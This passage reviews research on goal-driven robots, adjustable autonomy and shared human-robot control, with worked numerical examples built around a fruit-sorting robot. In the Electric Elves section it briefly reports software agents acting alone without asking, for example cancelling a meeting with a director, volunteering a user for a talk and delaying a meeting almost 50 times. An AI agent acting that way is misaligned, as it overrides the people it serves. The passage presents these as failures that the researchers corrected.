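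Suppose a robot tried to minimize the weighted sum of the four drives. The table gives this sum at five moments, with the hand and both apples at the same y-coordinate.

| Situation | x of hand | x of red apple | x of green apple | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, gripper empty | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Holding the red apple on the right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Red apple released | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
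| Holding the green apple on the left | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Green apple released, job finished | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 |

Letting go of an apple always adds 0.8, because both in-hand drives rise by 1 and their weights are 0.2 and 0.6. A short-sighted robot would therefore never put down the red apple. A robot that planned ahead would go on to pick up the green apple, but would then keep holding it.

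The formulas have another flaw, because g records whether the gripper is holding something but not which apple it holds. If the robot holds the green apple directly above the red one, the hand's x and y match those of both apples, and both in-hand drives are zero. If it does this on the line x = 0.5, the placing drives are zero as well. By these formulas the task is then finished, even though the robot is still holding one apple above the other in the middle of the table. The paper simplifies the formulas for readability, so the actual code may contain a safeguard.

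e-MDB avoids the first problem in part, because it does not add up the drives. Romero and colleagues keep a separate utility for each one, so while the robot is working on "red apple on the right", a rise in "red apple in hand" does not count against letting go. But a robot that always serves the largest weighted drive would still go wrong. In the last row of the table, green in hand has a weighted drive of 0.6, red in hand has 0.28, and the placing drives are zero. The robot would pick up the green apple it had just put down.

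Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues do not explain how the robot switches off an in-hand mission after placing the object. e-MDB can inhibit goals that don't fit the context, which may be enough to do this. In the 2025 test, placing the cylinder was a ready-made skill, so the robot didn't have to learn to let go from its drives. The researchers counted steps only until the robot achieved the purpose, so a robot that later took the cylinder out again would have scored just as well.

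Sub-goals, as Fallas Hernández and colleagues use them in their version of e-MDB, could fix this. A sub-goal gets its activation from the goal it serves and is always slightly less active than that goal. If "red apple in hand" were a sub-goal of "red apple on the right" instead of a separate mission, it would be active only while the apple was in the wrong place. The designer should also make the placing drive reach zero only when the gripper has let go, because holding the apple in the air over the right-hand side currently satisfies it.

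### Explicit missions or one trained model

An alternative without missions or drives is a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues discuss RT-2, an early example from 2023 that learned from internet and robot data and could handle some tasks it had never been trained on. They object that such a model contains no explicit goals or motivations, which makes it hard to interpret, regulate or correct.

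For example, anyone can find the flaw in the apple drives by working through them on paper, and a designer can fix it by changing one line. If an end-to-end model failed to let go of an apple, its developers would have to work out why from its behaviour or its internal computations, and then probably retrain it. A user can also lower the weight of a mission, a setting that an end-to-end model doesn't have.

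On the other hand, a drive can use only the quantities on the robot's list of perceptions. The apple drives work because the robot receives x_red and x_green as numbers. For "put the bruised peaches aside for jam", somebody would first have to build a bruise detector, whereas a vision-language-action model receives the whole image and may learn to recognise bruises from examples. Such a model also has fewer steps at which the meaning of an instruction can be lost. The October 2026 system passes the instruction through three language models in turn, and an ambiguity left by the first can ruin the drives written by the third.

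End-to-end models have also worked in much messier places. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. In the same year, however, the benchmark study *LIBERO-PRO* found that models scoring above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks could drop to zero when the objects, their positions or the instructions changed. Some repeated the same movements even when the instruction was gibberish. Such a robot may appear to follow instructions only because its user keeps requesting actions it would have performed anyway.

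For now, there is stronger evidence of what robots can do in ordinary homes with end-to-end models, but explicit missions have the stronger case for letting people inspect and change a robot's goals. The October 2026 experiments didn't include an end-to-end model, so they can't show which approach does a given job better.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. In SayCan, an earlier system that Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues describe, a language model ranks ready-made skills by how well they fit the instruction, and a separate function estimates which are feasible at that moment. SayCan can't add new skills or goals. Similarly, a designer could make a vision-language-action model one of the skills in e-MDB, with explicit drives determining when the robot uses it. People could then inspect why the robot had started to pick up an apple, but not how the model produced the finger movements.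 The designer would still need a separate layer to block dangerous movements.

### What PILLAR-Robots set out to do and what it showed

Much of this work comes from PILLAR-Robots, a European project that ran from October 2022 to September 2026, according to ISTC's *autonomous robotics* page. The Universidade da Coruña coordinated it, with nearly €4 million from the European Union. The official project description, CORDIS's *Robots that can "think" autonomously in purposeful ways for real-life scenarios*, lists three application areas: farming and food, educational entertainment, and industry and retail. The project aimed to reach technology readiness level 5 in each, a stage at which the technology has been validated in a realistic environment but is not yet a finished product.

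The teams had started real-world tests by March 2025, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The same report lists savings or productivity gains of 20% and 20 early adopters of the products as hoped-for long-term effects, not measured results.

In November 2026, the coordinator announced in Universidade da Coruña's *O CITIC da UDC impulsa unha nova xeración de robots* (2026) that the project had implemented and validated e-MDB in three demonstrators, as originally planned. This is the coordinator's own account. The list of project reports in CORDIS's *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots* partly describes the settings. For farming, the project set performance targets for picking, sorting and packing fruit and vegetables, and described a simplified version of a small firm's post-harvest workplace. For education, it adapted two existing robots,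 Robobo and TIAGo.

The research papers offer more detail but cover simpler situations. The fruit-weighing task, the closest to farming, ran in a simulator, and the H-GRAIL and cylinder experiments used a few objects on a table. The results support the claim that a robot can find goals and order its skills when guided by drives, but they don't show that it can do a day's work in a packing shed or a classroom.

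In *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026), some of the project's own researchers, including its coordinator, Richard Duro, wrote that fully open-ended learning is far from what applied robotics needs, because people mostly build robots for a specific purpose. They still expect its techniques to help where instructions are incomplete or the surroundings keep changing.

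They also argue that nobody can align such a robot completely, because people disagree about values and change them, and designers can't foresee everything the robot will learn. Designers should therefore make sure the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and that people can revise their assessment of it. They compare this to building a playground, where the builder can't stop children from falling but can make sure they don't fall far or land on anything hard. By that standard, a shop owner might accept a fruit robot that occasionally practises with the wrong crate, but not one that could learn to open the till.

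## Deciding when the robot should hand a decision to a person

Suppose the fruit robot picks up a quince and can't tell whether it belongs with the pears or the apples. A worker would probably know, but the worker may be serving a customer, and fruit is piling up behind the quince. Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to vary its own autonomy by passing such a decision to someone else or taking it back. To use it well, the robot has to weigh the benefit of a better decision against the delay in getting it.

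### Strategies for asking

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe formalised this choice in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after a simpler method had failed. Their test bed, Electric Elves, used a team of software agents rather than robots to handle office chores for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

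The first version of Friday learned from examples when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then had Friday act alone if it got no answer within five minutes, but this caused new problems. One agent cancelled a meeting with the division director and, another time, volunteered its user for an unwanted presentation. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its time limit had run out. One meeting was delayed almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

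Scerri and colleagues considered the choice between handing over a decision and making it alone too rigid. They replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of two kinds of action. The agent can give the decision to someone, possibly with a time limit, or change its arrangements with others to allow more time. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. HDHA means that the agent asks the human, arranges more time (D), asks again and finally decides itself. The sequence stops as soon as anyone makes the decision.

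### How long to wait

For a strategy that asks a person and then acts alone at time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ f(t)(Q_H − W(t)) dt + Prob(no answer by T) × (Q_A − W(T))

Here f(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, and W(t) is the total value lost by waiting until then. Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the human's decision and the agent's.

Suppose putting the quince in the right crate is worth 10 and putting it in the wrong one is worth −4. The robot would be right half the time, so acting alone is worth 3. The worker would be right 95% of the time, so an answer is worth 9.3. Answers arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute, or after five minutes on average, the same figure Scerri and colleagues used for people at their desks. Fruit piles up during the wait, which reduces the value by 0.5t per minute at minute t.

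If the robot has had no answer yet, another minute of waiting brings one with a probability of roughly 0.2, and an answer would improve the outcome by 9.3 − 3 = 6.3. Waiting therefore gains 0.2 × 6.3 = 1.26 per minute. The robot should stop when the cost reaches the same rate:

0.5t = 1.26, so t ≈ 2.5 minutes

| Longest wait | Chance of an answer in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.00 |
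| 2.5 minutes | 39% | 4.35 |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 3.68 |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 1.02 |
| No limit | 100% | −3.20 |

Waiting without a limit is the worst option in the table, although it always gets the worker's answer. This result depends on the penalty per minute rising as the robot waits. If the penalty stayed at 1 per minute, it would always be less than the 1.26 gained by waiting, so the robot should wait for as long as it takes. If it stayed at 1.5 per minute, the robot shouldn't ask at all.

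The robot might also buy time by moving the quince to a spare tray, which resets the waiting penalty to zero. Asking again is then worth 4.35, compared with 3 for acting alone, so the move is worthwhile if its own penalty is less than 1.35. But if that penalty is always 0.5, the same calculation favours another delay every time, and the robot never decides for itself. Friday's 50 delays are an example of this. In the revised system, the penalty for a delay depended on how often the meeting had already moved, and a fourth delay was impossible.

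### Results from the office

For each meeting, Friday chose its strategies by solving an MDP with 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location and any reply. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone had a value of 14.8 in the underlying model, compared with −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely and 41.9 for asking before eventually acting.

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier serious mistakes recurred after they introduced the MDP. This is a before-and-after comparison in the researchers' own office, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the strategies. The agents also led some users to start arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting.

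As the researchers raised the penalty for delaying a meeting, Friday's strategies had it ask the user more often at first and then less often. The user's judgement was most valuable between the extremes, because a mistake did little harm when the penalty was small, and Friday could safely rule out a delay without help when it was very large.

Users could also forbid certain actions, such as making any decision without them in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planner first avoided forbidden actions, then satisfied as many requirements as possible, and only then maximised expected value. Because this order was strict, no gain in expected value could outweigh a ban.

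### Learning which actions need a person

A designer rarely knows in advance which actions a robot can manage alone. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) let the robot learn this from people's reactions. A competence-aware system chooses an action and a level of autonomy as a pair, such as "move the figs, with approval". Its states also record the level it has just used.

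| Level | The person's part | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Performs the action | None | Follows the person's way of acting |
| 1, verified | Decides beforehand whether to allow it | Approval or disapproval | The robot acts if approved; otherwise nothing changes |
| 2, supervised | Watches and can take over | Override or none | The robot acts unless the person takes over |
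| 3, unsupervised | None | None | The robot acts |

The transition function combines these possibilities with the robot's predictions of the feedback. At level 2, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ through action a is

Prob(no override) × T(s, a, s′) + Prob(override) × τ(s, a, s′)

where T describes what happens when the robot acts and τ what happens when the person does.

An autonomy profile, κ(s, a), lists the levels that people permit for each action in each state. Among the policies that respect this profile, the robot looks for the one with the lowest expected cost of reaching its goal. The cost includes the person's effort. Suppose moving a tray of figs costs 1 if the robot does it and 10 if a worker does it, and asking costs 3. If the worker approves with probability p and otherwise moves the tray, asking has an expected cost of

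3 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 13 − 9p

This is below 10 when p is greater than 1/3. A robot that expects approval less often than that should give the worker the job straight away.

The robot improves its estimate of p as it collects answers. If a higher level of autonomy looks more efficient but falls outside its profile, the robot needs a person's permission before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They advise designers to start with tight limits where failure would have serious consequences and looser ones elsewhere.

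Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy for an action, given perfect knowledge of how the person will respond. Competence therefore depends on both the person and the robot. If a worker wrongly distrusts the gripper and refuses every request, the robot has low competence at moving figs, however well it grips them. They prove that the robot's choices converge to its competence if the person responds consistently and with fixed probabilities, the robot keeps encountering every situation, and the person is willing to permit each level on the way to the optimal one.

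In the first simulation, a campus delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors. In the first episode, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By episode 150 it asked for none, performing 87.5% unsupervised and leaving 12.5% to a person. After about 275 pieces of feedback, it had learned the best level of autonomy in almost all the states it could still reach. When the deliveries varied, it needed about 450 episodes and 375 pieces of feedback to do as well across the whole campus.

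In the second simulation, a car passed an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. The car learned the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of states from fewer than 60 pieces of feedback. It could ask for approval before pulling out, but once in the oncoming lane its profile allowed only manual control or supervision, because it could no longer stop and wait for a reply. Basich and colleagues left trials with real people to future work.

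*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, published by the same group later in 2020, addresses feedback that seems inconsistent because the robot doesn't perceive what the person is reacting to. In one example, a robot gets permission to open a closed door half the time. Once it takes the door's size into account, it finds that people always approve light doors and never heavy ones. The robot searches its unused sensor data for features that explain people's answers, which raised its competence and lowered its costs in simulation. The method can't help if the robot's sensors can't detect the relevant difference, just as a camera alone could not tell the real banana from the plastic one.

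A journal version of the competence-aware model appeared in 2023. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), which cites it, examines how a robot can assess how far to trust its own decisions. By late 2026, researchers were considering similar methods for software agents. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that transfer-of-control methods could govern when these agents act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. Models for these methods would have to account for uncertain results from software tools, whether an action is reversible, what the agent is allowed to do, and whether a person is available.

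### When both want control

So far the robot has decided when to involve a person, but a worker may also step in without being asked. If the worker pulls the arm to the left while the robot is moving it to the right, one of them has to yield.

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, classify such conflicts by who disrupts whose plan. The parties are the operator, the robot, the outside world and the procedures that the operator and robot are supposed to follow. An operator's order may contradict the robot's plan, be physically impossible, or break a shop rule, and the robot may interrupt the operator with an urgent action. To detect conflicts, the system records when each resource, including tasks and permissions, is available and who produced it. When execution no longer matches the plan, an authority-sharing function has the planner reallocate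 the resources.

They objected that most earlier systems accepted the operator's commands without evaluating them, even though operators make mistakes. They proposed an alternative for a ground vehicle that searches for fires, but had not yet tested it with operators.

In other designs, the person's choice overrides the robot's. Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*, studied a powered wheelchair with three levels of assistance. At the lowest level, the wheelchair only followed the joystick. The middle level blocked commands that would cause a collision, and the highest combined the user's commands with the wheelchair's own. An automatic rule raised the level after the wheelchair had spent more than three seconds within 0.65 metres of an obstacle, and lowered it after more than three seconds beyond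 0.75 metres. The user could request a change at any time, and this request always took precedence over the automatic one.

Sixteen participants, none with motor impairments, drove the wheelchair through obstacle courses while doing a second task on a tablet. The users and the automatic rule together requested 1,044 changes in the level of assistance. Miller and colleagues trained models to predict these changes. Data on the interaction between user and wheelchair, such as how far their commands differed, were the most informative, while adding data about the surroundings helped little. A robot might therefore use repeated disagreement as a sign that the level of assistance is wrong.

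Giving the person the final decision on the robot's level of autonomy protects a wheelchair user's independence and is easy to understand. But a user who chooses the lowest level beside a wall loses the automatic stop. A designer can avoid this by letting the user choose the level while a separate safety layer blocks collisions at every level.

An override is also useful only to someone who can tell when to use it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) argues that people should lead, partly because this preserves accountability and the user's sense of control. It adds that users need an accurate idea of what the system can do, is doing and will probably do next.

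### One operator and many robots

If robots rarely need help, one person can look after several. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's average workload for N robots as

N × (intervention time / running time)

In trials of four handling tasks with a single robot, a person intervened for 21 to 45 seconds in runs of roughly 17 to 41 minutes. At these rates, an operator overseeing ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task.

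These averages don't show how often two robots would need help at once. If ten robots doing the most demanding task needed help independently, at least two would need it at the same time about 3.6% of the time. In a shop, they would hardly be independent, because one delivery of unfamiliar fruit could confuse all ten. *Reverse to Advance* proposes staggering the robots' work and queuing their requests, so that only the waiting robots pause, but it doesn't test this on a fleet.

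The operator also has to notice which robot needs attention. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a model to choose that robot. They assumed that an operator with only a few robots can watch them all and picks one with probabilities given by a softmax over their scores φ. A robot's score measures how useful it would be to take over that robot in its present state. The model learns φ from the operator's choices, then switches the operator to the highest-scoring robot in a larger fleet.

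In a simulated navigation task, a model trained on four robots chose which of twelve robots to help, and its choices matched the simulated operator's true preference 79% of the time. A simpler model matched only 32% of the time because it treated every unchosen robot as not needing help, when an operator may pass over a robot that needs help to rescue one in worse trouble. Twelve people who each managed twelve simulated robots also did significantly better with the model's help. But because the model determines which robots the operator looks at, the operator may never see a kind of failure that was absent from the training examples.

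Another method is to alert a person, who watches the robot and decides whether to take over. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), each robot has a predictor that sends this alert when it detects signs of a coming anomaly. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study across 96 robots, operators instead monitor the robots as they work. After an operator corrects a robot, it can resume its work, and the operator's actions help train a policy that the robots share.

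Some systems allocate work as well as the operator's attention. *HECTOR* (2026) lets an operator move a robot from one team to another during a mission. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes an earlier system, ATA-HRL, that learned to reassign tasks and levels of autonomy among several people and robots. ATA-HRL outperformed fixed levels of autonomy when conditions changed.

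### Whether the person is available, attentive and right

Much of the evidence on how quickly people take over comes from drivers of partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when doing something mentally demanding. A robot driving at half a metre per second would cover about 1.4 metres in the average time and almost 10 metres in the longest. Taking over from a robot in a shop may take longer still, because a worker may first have to cross the room.

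A fast takeover is not always safe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover quality also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to look back at the road and press the switch. A robot should therefore explain the problem when it asks for help, and preferably be able to stop safely while it waits. The robots in *MOSAIC* (2026), for example, pause their missions when they need an operator to choose where to take a measurement.

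People may also fail to step in at all. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include this possibility in the decision. Suppose human control would save an amount Δ in future costs. An attempted override costs h and succeeds with probability p, so its expected benefit is pΔ − h. A handover that the robot also requests is certain to succeed but costs an extra a, for a benefit of Δ − h − a. For some value of Δ to make an override the best choice, p must be at least

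h / (h + a)

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. If the probability that the person will step in is below 0.6, the designer should not rely on unprompted overrides.

They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set altitude. The method's total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant autonomy. The paper's conclusion gives much larger savings, which don't match these figures. A rule that called in the human whenever the error was large did worst, at 55.3, because it didn't account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human wouldn't respond. They also simulated the human, using values of p they chose themselves.

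In a real shop, the robot would have to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the worker overrides the robot when it has not asked for help. A low count could mean that the worker saw no reason to intervene or that the worker wasn't looking. Competence-aware systems have the same weakness, because a robot under supervision may take a distracted worker's silence as a sign that it can work alone. Designers could check the worker's attention separately, for example with occasional requests whose right answer they already know.

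Even an attentive person can be wrong, but Scerri and colleagues assumed that any answer from a user was correct. In the quince example, if a tired worker is right only 70% of the time, an answer is worth 5.8 instead of 9.3, and the robot should wait only about 1.1 minutes. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that the timing and position of people's interventions varied with their expertise, and experts were more consistent. A model trained on an expert's decisions may therefore predict a new employee's decisions poorly.

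Even with better estimates, the optimisation would still have the robot decide more on its own when people are harder to reach. If the worker takes 20 minutes to answer on average, the robot should stop waiting for an answer about the quince after about 38 seconds. Scerri and colleagues found that Friday took complete autonomy when it expected a long enough delay. That is reasonable for a quince, but the owner may want to decide whether to throw out the bruised peaches, however long it takes. The owner can reserve that decision by forbidding the robot to act alone, either through a constraint like those in Electric Elves or through the autonomy profile. The robot then needs something harmless to do while it waits, such as putting the peaches in the fridge.

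## Combining a person's commands with the robot's own

In shared control, the person and the robot act together, whereas a handover puts one or the other in charge. A worker might use a joystick to steer the fruit robot's arm roughly towards a pear while the robot corrects the last few centimetres, which are hard to judge through a camera. The designer has to decide how to combine the two commands into one movement.

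### Linear blending

The usual method is a weighted average:

u = a × u_robot + (1 − a) × u_human

Here u_human is the person's command, such as a velocity set with the joystick, and u_robot is the command the robot would follow by itself. The weight a, from 0 to 1, is the robot's share of control. At 0 the person drives the robot directly, and at 1 the person's command has no effect. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, called this formula a de facto standard, with many uses in powered wheelchairs.

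The simplest way to combine the two sets of commands is with a fixed weight. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a weight of 0.5 that applied whenever the person gave a command. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) let users set the weight with a dial.

Other systems guess what the person is reaching for and take a larger share as the guess becomes more certain. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, infer the goal from the person's gaze and movements. Their robot's share is

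a = 1 − H / log n

where H is the entropy of the robot's belief about the goal and n is the number of possible goals. With six fruits in a tray and no evidence yet, a is 0. When the robot is 90% sure of the pear, and the other 10% is spread evenly, a is 0.73. But if it has ruled out four fruits and is torn equally between a pear and a lime, a is already 0.61. The formula pulls the arm towards the average position of the goals, weighted by belief, so the robot would then pull towards the gap between the two fruits.

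A designer can also base the weight, *a*, on danger. For example, *a* might rise from 0 when the nearest obstacle is a metre away to 1 when it is 20 centimetres away. Genua and colleagues cite a method that accounts for distance to obstacles, contact force and speed.

### Two safe commands, one collision

Suppose a worker is driving the fruit robot towards a stack of crates and steers 30 degrees to the left of it at full speed. The robot plans to pass 30 degrees to the right at the same speed. Both routes are safe. As fractions of full speed, each command has a forward part of cos 30° ≈ 0.87 and a sideways part of 0.5. If the two commands are blended equally, the sideways parts cancel, and the robot drives straight into the crates at 87% of full speed.

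If the robot has to turn at least 20 degrees to clear the stack, it hits the crates at every weight from about 0.19 to 0.81.

| Robot's share a | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25° left | Clears the crates, with little help from the robot |
| 0.3 | 13° left | Hits the crates |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Hits the crates |
| 0.7 | 13° right | Hits the crates |
| 0.9 | 25° right | Clears the crates, but overrules the person |

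A weight that depends on danger can make this worse. As the robot gets closer to the crates, the weight a rises through the middle of its range, which turns the robot away from the person's safe route just when it has the least room.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a weight based on agreement:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the two commands. In the crates example θ is 60 degrees, so a is about 0.95 and the robot passes safely on the right. It overrules the worker, though, whose own route was just as safe. Under this rule, the person gets the larger share only by pushing more than 90 degrees away from the robot's direction. A separate safety filter could stop the robot before it hit anything, but it might then stand in front of the crates with a clear route on either side.

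### Deciding the share and the mixture together

Trautman's *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy* (2015) traces such problems to the use of two separate algorithms. One works out how much control the person and the robot should each have, and the other mixes their commands accordingly. By then the robot has reduced its plans to one best command, so the second algorithm can't consider the robot's other acceptable route, on the left.

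Trautman proposes a single probability distribution over h, the path the person wants, f, the robot's path, and o, the paths of obstacles and other people:

p(h, f, o | data) ∝ ψ(h, f) × p(h | data) × p(f, o | data)

The factor p(h | data) predicts what the person wants from their commands so far, and p(f, o | data) is high for safe and efficient paths. The remaining factor, which Trautman calls agreeability, can be

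ψ(h, f) = exp(−(h − f)² / 2γ)

It is highest when the robot's path matches the person's, and γ sets how far apart the two paths may be. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows the path f in that combination.

In the crates example, we can describe each path by its direction. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 60% to passing on the right and 40% to passing on the left, each with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and γ corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The left route agrees with the worker's command. The right route is 60 degrees away from it, which multiplies its probability by

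exp(−60² / (2 × (10² + 5²))) ≈ 0.0000006

The left route is now more than a million times as probable as the right one, so the robot goes left with the worker, although it would have gone right by itself. The model can also improve a bad command. If the worker steers only 5 degrees left, which would hit the crates, the most probable direction is 25 degrees left.

Linear blending is a special case of this model in which the robot takes the person's command literally and considers only one route. The robot's share of control is then γ / (γ + σ²), where σ² is the variance of its route, so the robot gets more control when it is more certain of its route. Trautman proves that if the person or the robot has more than one plausible route, linear blending does not, in general, jointly optimize agreeability, safety and efficiency.

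The model also handles delays. If video takes a second to reach the operator and the command takes another second to come back, the robot receives an instruction that is two seconds out of date. The robot treats the instruction as evidence of what the operator wanted. As that evidence ages, the prediction of what the operator wants now becomes less certain, so the robot relies more on its own plan.

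Trautman argues that the model removes the need for rules of thumb about the weights, but the designer still has to choose γ. If γ's standard deviation were 3 degrees instead of 10, the worker who steered 5 degrees left would pull the robot to about 12 degrees left, and it would hit the crates. Trautman did no experiments. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), other researchers have since applied the framework to wheelchair navigation. The paper objects that simplifying the framework to linear blending ignores how people's behaviour can follow several patterns and change over time.

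### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, model assistance as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which is an MDP where the robot can't observe part of the state. Here the hidden part is the person's goal. The robot has a belief b(g) about each possible goal g, updates it from the person's commands, and chooses the action that minimises

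Σ b(g) × C(action, g)

where the sum runs over the goals and C is the expected cost of taking the action now and then completing goal g.

Suppose a pear and a lime lie side by side on the left, and a quince lies on the right. The robot's belief is 40% for the pear, 40% for the lime and 20% for the quince. The table gives the seconds needed to pick up each fruit after each possible first move.

| First move | Pear | Lime | Quince | Average, weighted by belief |
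|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the pear | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Between the pear and the lime | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Towards the quince | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |

A system that waited until one goal was more than 50% likely would not help yet. This one moves between the pear and the lime, which helps with either goal. It would also avoid the crates, because it averages costs, whereas linear blending averages commands. A collision has a high cost whatever the person's goal is, so its average cost is also high.

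Solving the POMDP exactly is intractable, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. It estimates costs as if the robot would learn the true goal right after its next action, so it assigns no value to movements made only to find out what the person wants.

A user study compared this method with the standard approach of predicting the person's goal and then blending their commands with the robot's. Participants finished faster and used the controls less with this method, but their ratings of the two systems were mixed. They described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

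Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, call methods of this kind policy shaping. The person's command feeds into the robot's decision, and only that decision reaches the motors, whereas blending produces the two commands in parallel and combines them at the end. They note that shaping takes more computation and that users report feeling less comfortable with it, even when it performs better. Their discomfort is understandable, since pushing the joystick fully left doesn't guarantee that the arm will go left. Yousefi and colleagues still chose shaping for a tree-felling machine, where it worked particularly well with an erratic, uncooperative operator.

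### Learned assistance

Both Genua's and Javdani's methods need a list of possible goals. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a generative model, which learns to produce actions like those in its training data. The model treats the person's command as an expert's command with noise added, and removes the noise. A setting for the assumed amount of noise limits how far the model can change the command. FlashBack removes the noise in one step, rather than the many steps used by earlier systems of this type, and this took about one or two milliseconds in simulation.

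Ten people used it to put pegs into holes with a real robot arm. They saw the scene only through a side camera, which made depth hard to judge. Each person made six attempts with help and six without. Help raised the number of successes from 40 out of 60 to 50 out of 60 and cut the average time from 28.4 to 24.1 seconds.

FlashBack aims for the expert action nearest to the person's command, so a worker who steered left of the crates should get help passing on the left if the training data included that route. Sun and colleagues warn that a model trained on very uniform demonstrations may reject safe but unconventional movements. For example, the gripper could drift towards the standard grip when a worker prefers to lift grapes by the stalk. Sun and colleagues also leave open how to adjust the strength of the help during use.

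*Stiffness Copilot* (2026) describes other systems that start with weak assistance, use it to collect better demonstrations, and gradually take over more of the task.

Zhou and colleagues blended people's commands with those of π0.5, the vision-language-action model that had cleaned unfamiliar homes, so they needed no extra training. They compared equal blending, the agreement rule and takeover, in which any command from the person replaces the robot's. Fourteen people did two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also did two tasks with a real arm. Participants tried each task three times with each method, without knowing which method was active.

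| Method | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

With the real arm, all three shared methods did significantly better than the person or the robot alone. People gave commands less than half the time and reported a lower workload. None of the 13 participants ranked direct control first, and six ranked takeover first. In a separate case study, a person with quadriplegia used the system at home and worked faster than with direct control, with equal or better success.

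In simulation, equal blending did no better than the person alone. One task required people to push steadily against the model's direction, and at a = 0.5 equal and opposite commands cancel out. Takeover, which had the highest success rate with the real arm, doesn't average commands. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a robot that works until somebody corrects it.

In all three methods, the robot takes full control when the person gives no command, so letting go of the joystick doesn't stop the arm. In the system Collier and colleagues built, the arm moves only while the user is moving the joystick, which is a useful safeguard for a robot that works close to people.

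### When the robot guesses the wrong goal

Suppose a worker wants the lime, but the robot is 99% sure of the pear. These are the only two fruits, and they lie on opposite sides of the robot's hand. The worker pushes the joystick fully towards the lime, while the robot steers at full speed for the fruit it considers more likely. Suppose also that each joystick reading is three times as likely if the worker wants the lime as it is if the worker wants the pear. With the entropy rule, the hand moves as follows:

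| Readings so far | Belief in the pear | Robot's share a | Movement of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.92 | Towards the pear at 84% speed |
| 1 | 97% | 0.81 | Towards the pear at 62% speed |
| 2 | 92% | 0.59 | Towards the pear at 17% speed |
| 3 | 79% | 0.25 | Towards the lime at 50% speed |

After three readings the hand is moving the right way, even though the robot still assigns the pear a higher probability. The robot only has to become less certain for the worker to regain control. However, the designer has to be careful about what counts as evidence, because if the robot also used the hand's movement, which it partly causes, its own pull towards the pear would count as evidence for the pear.

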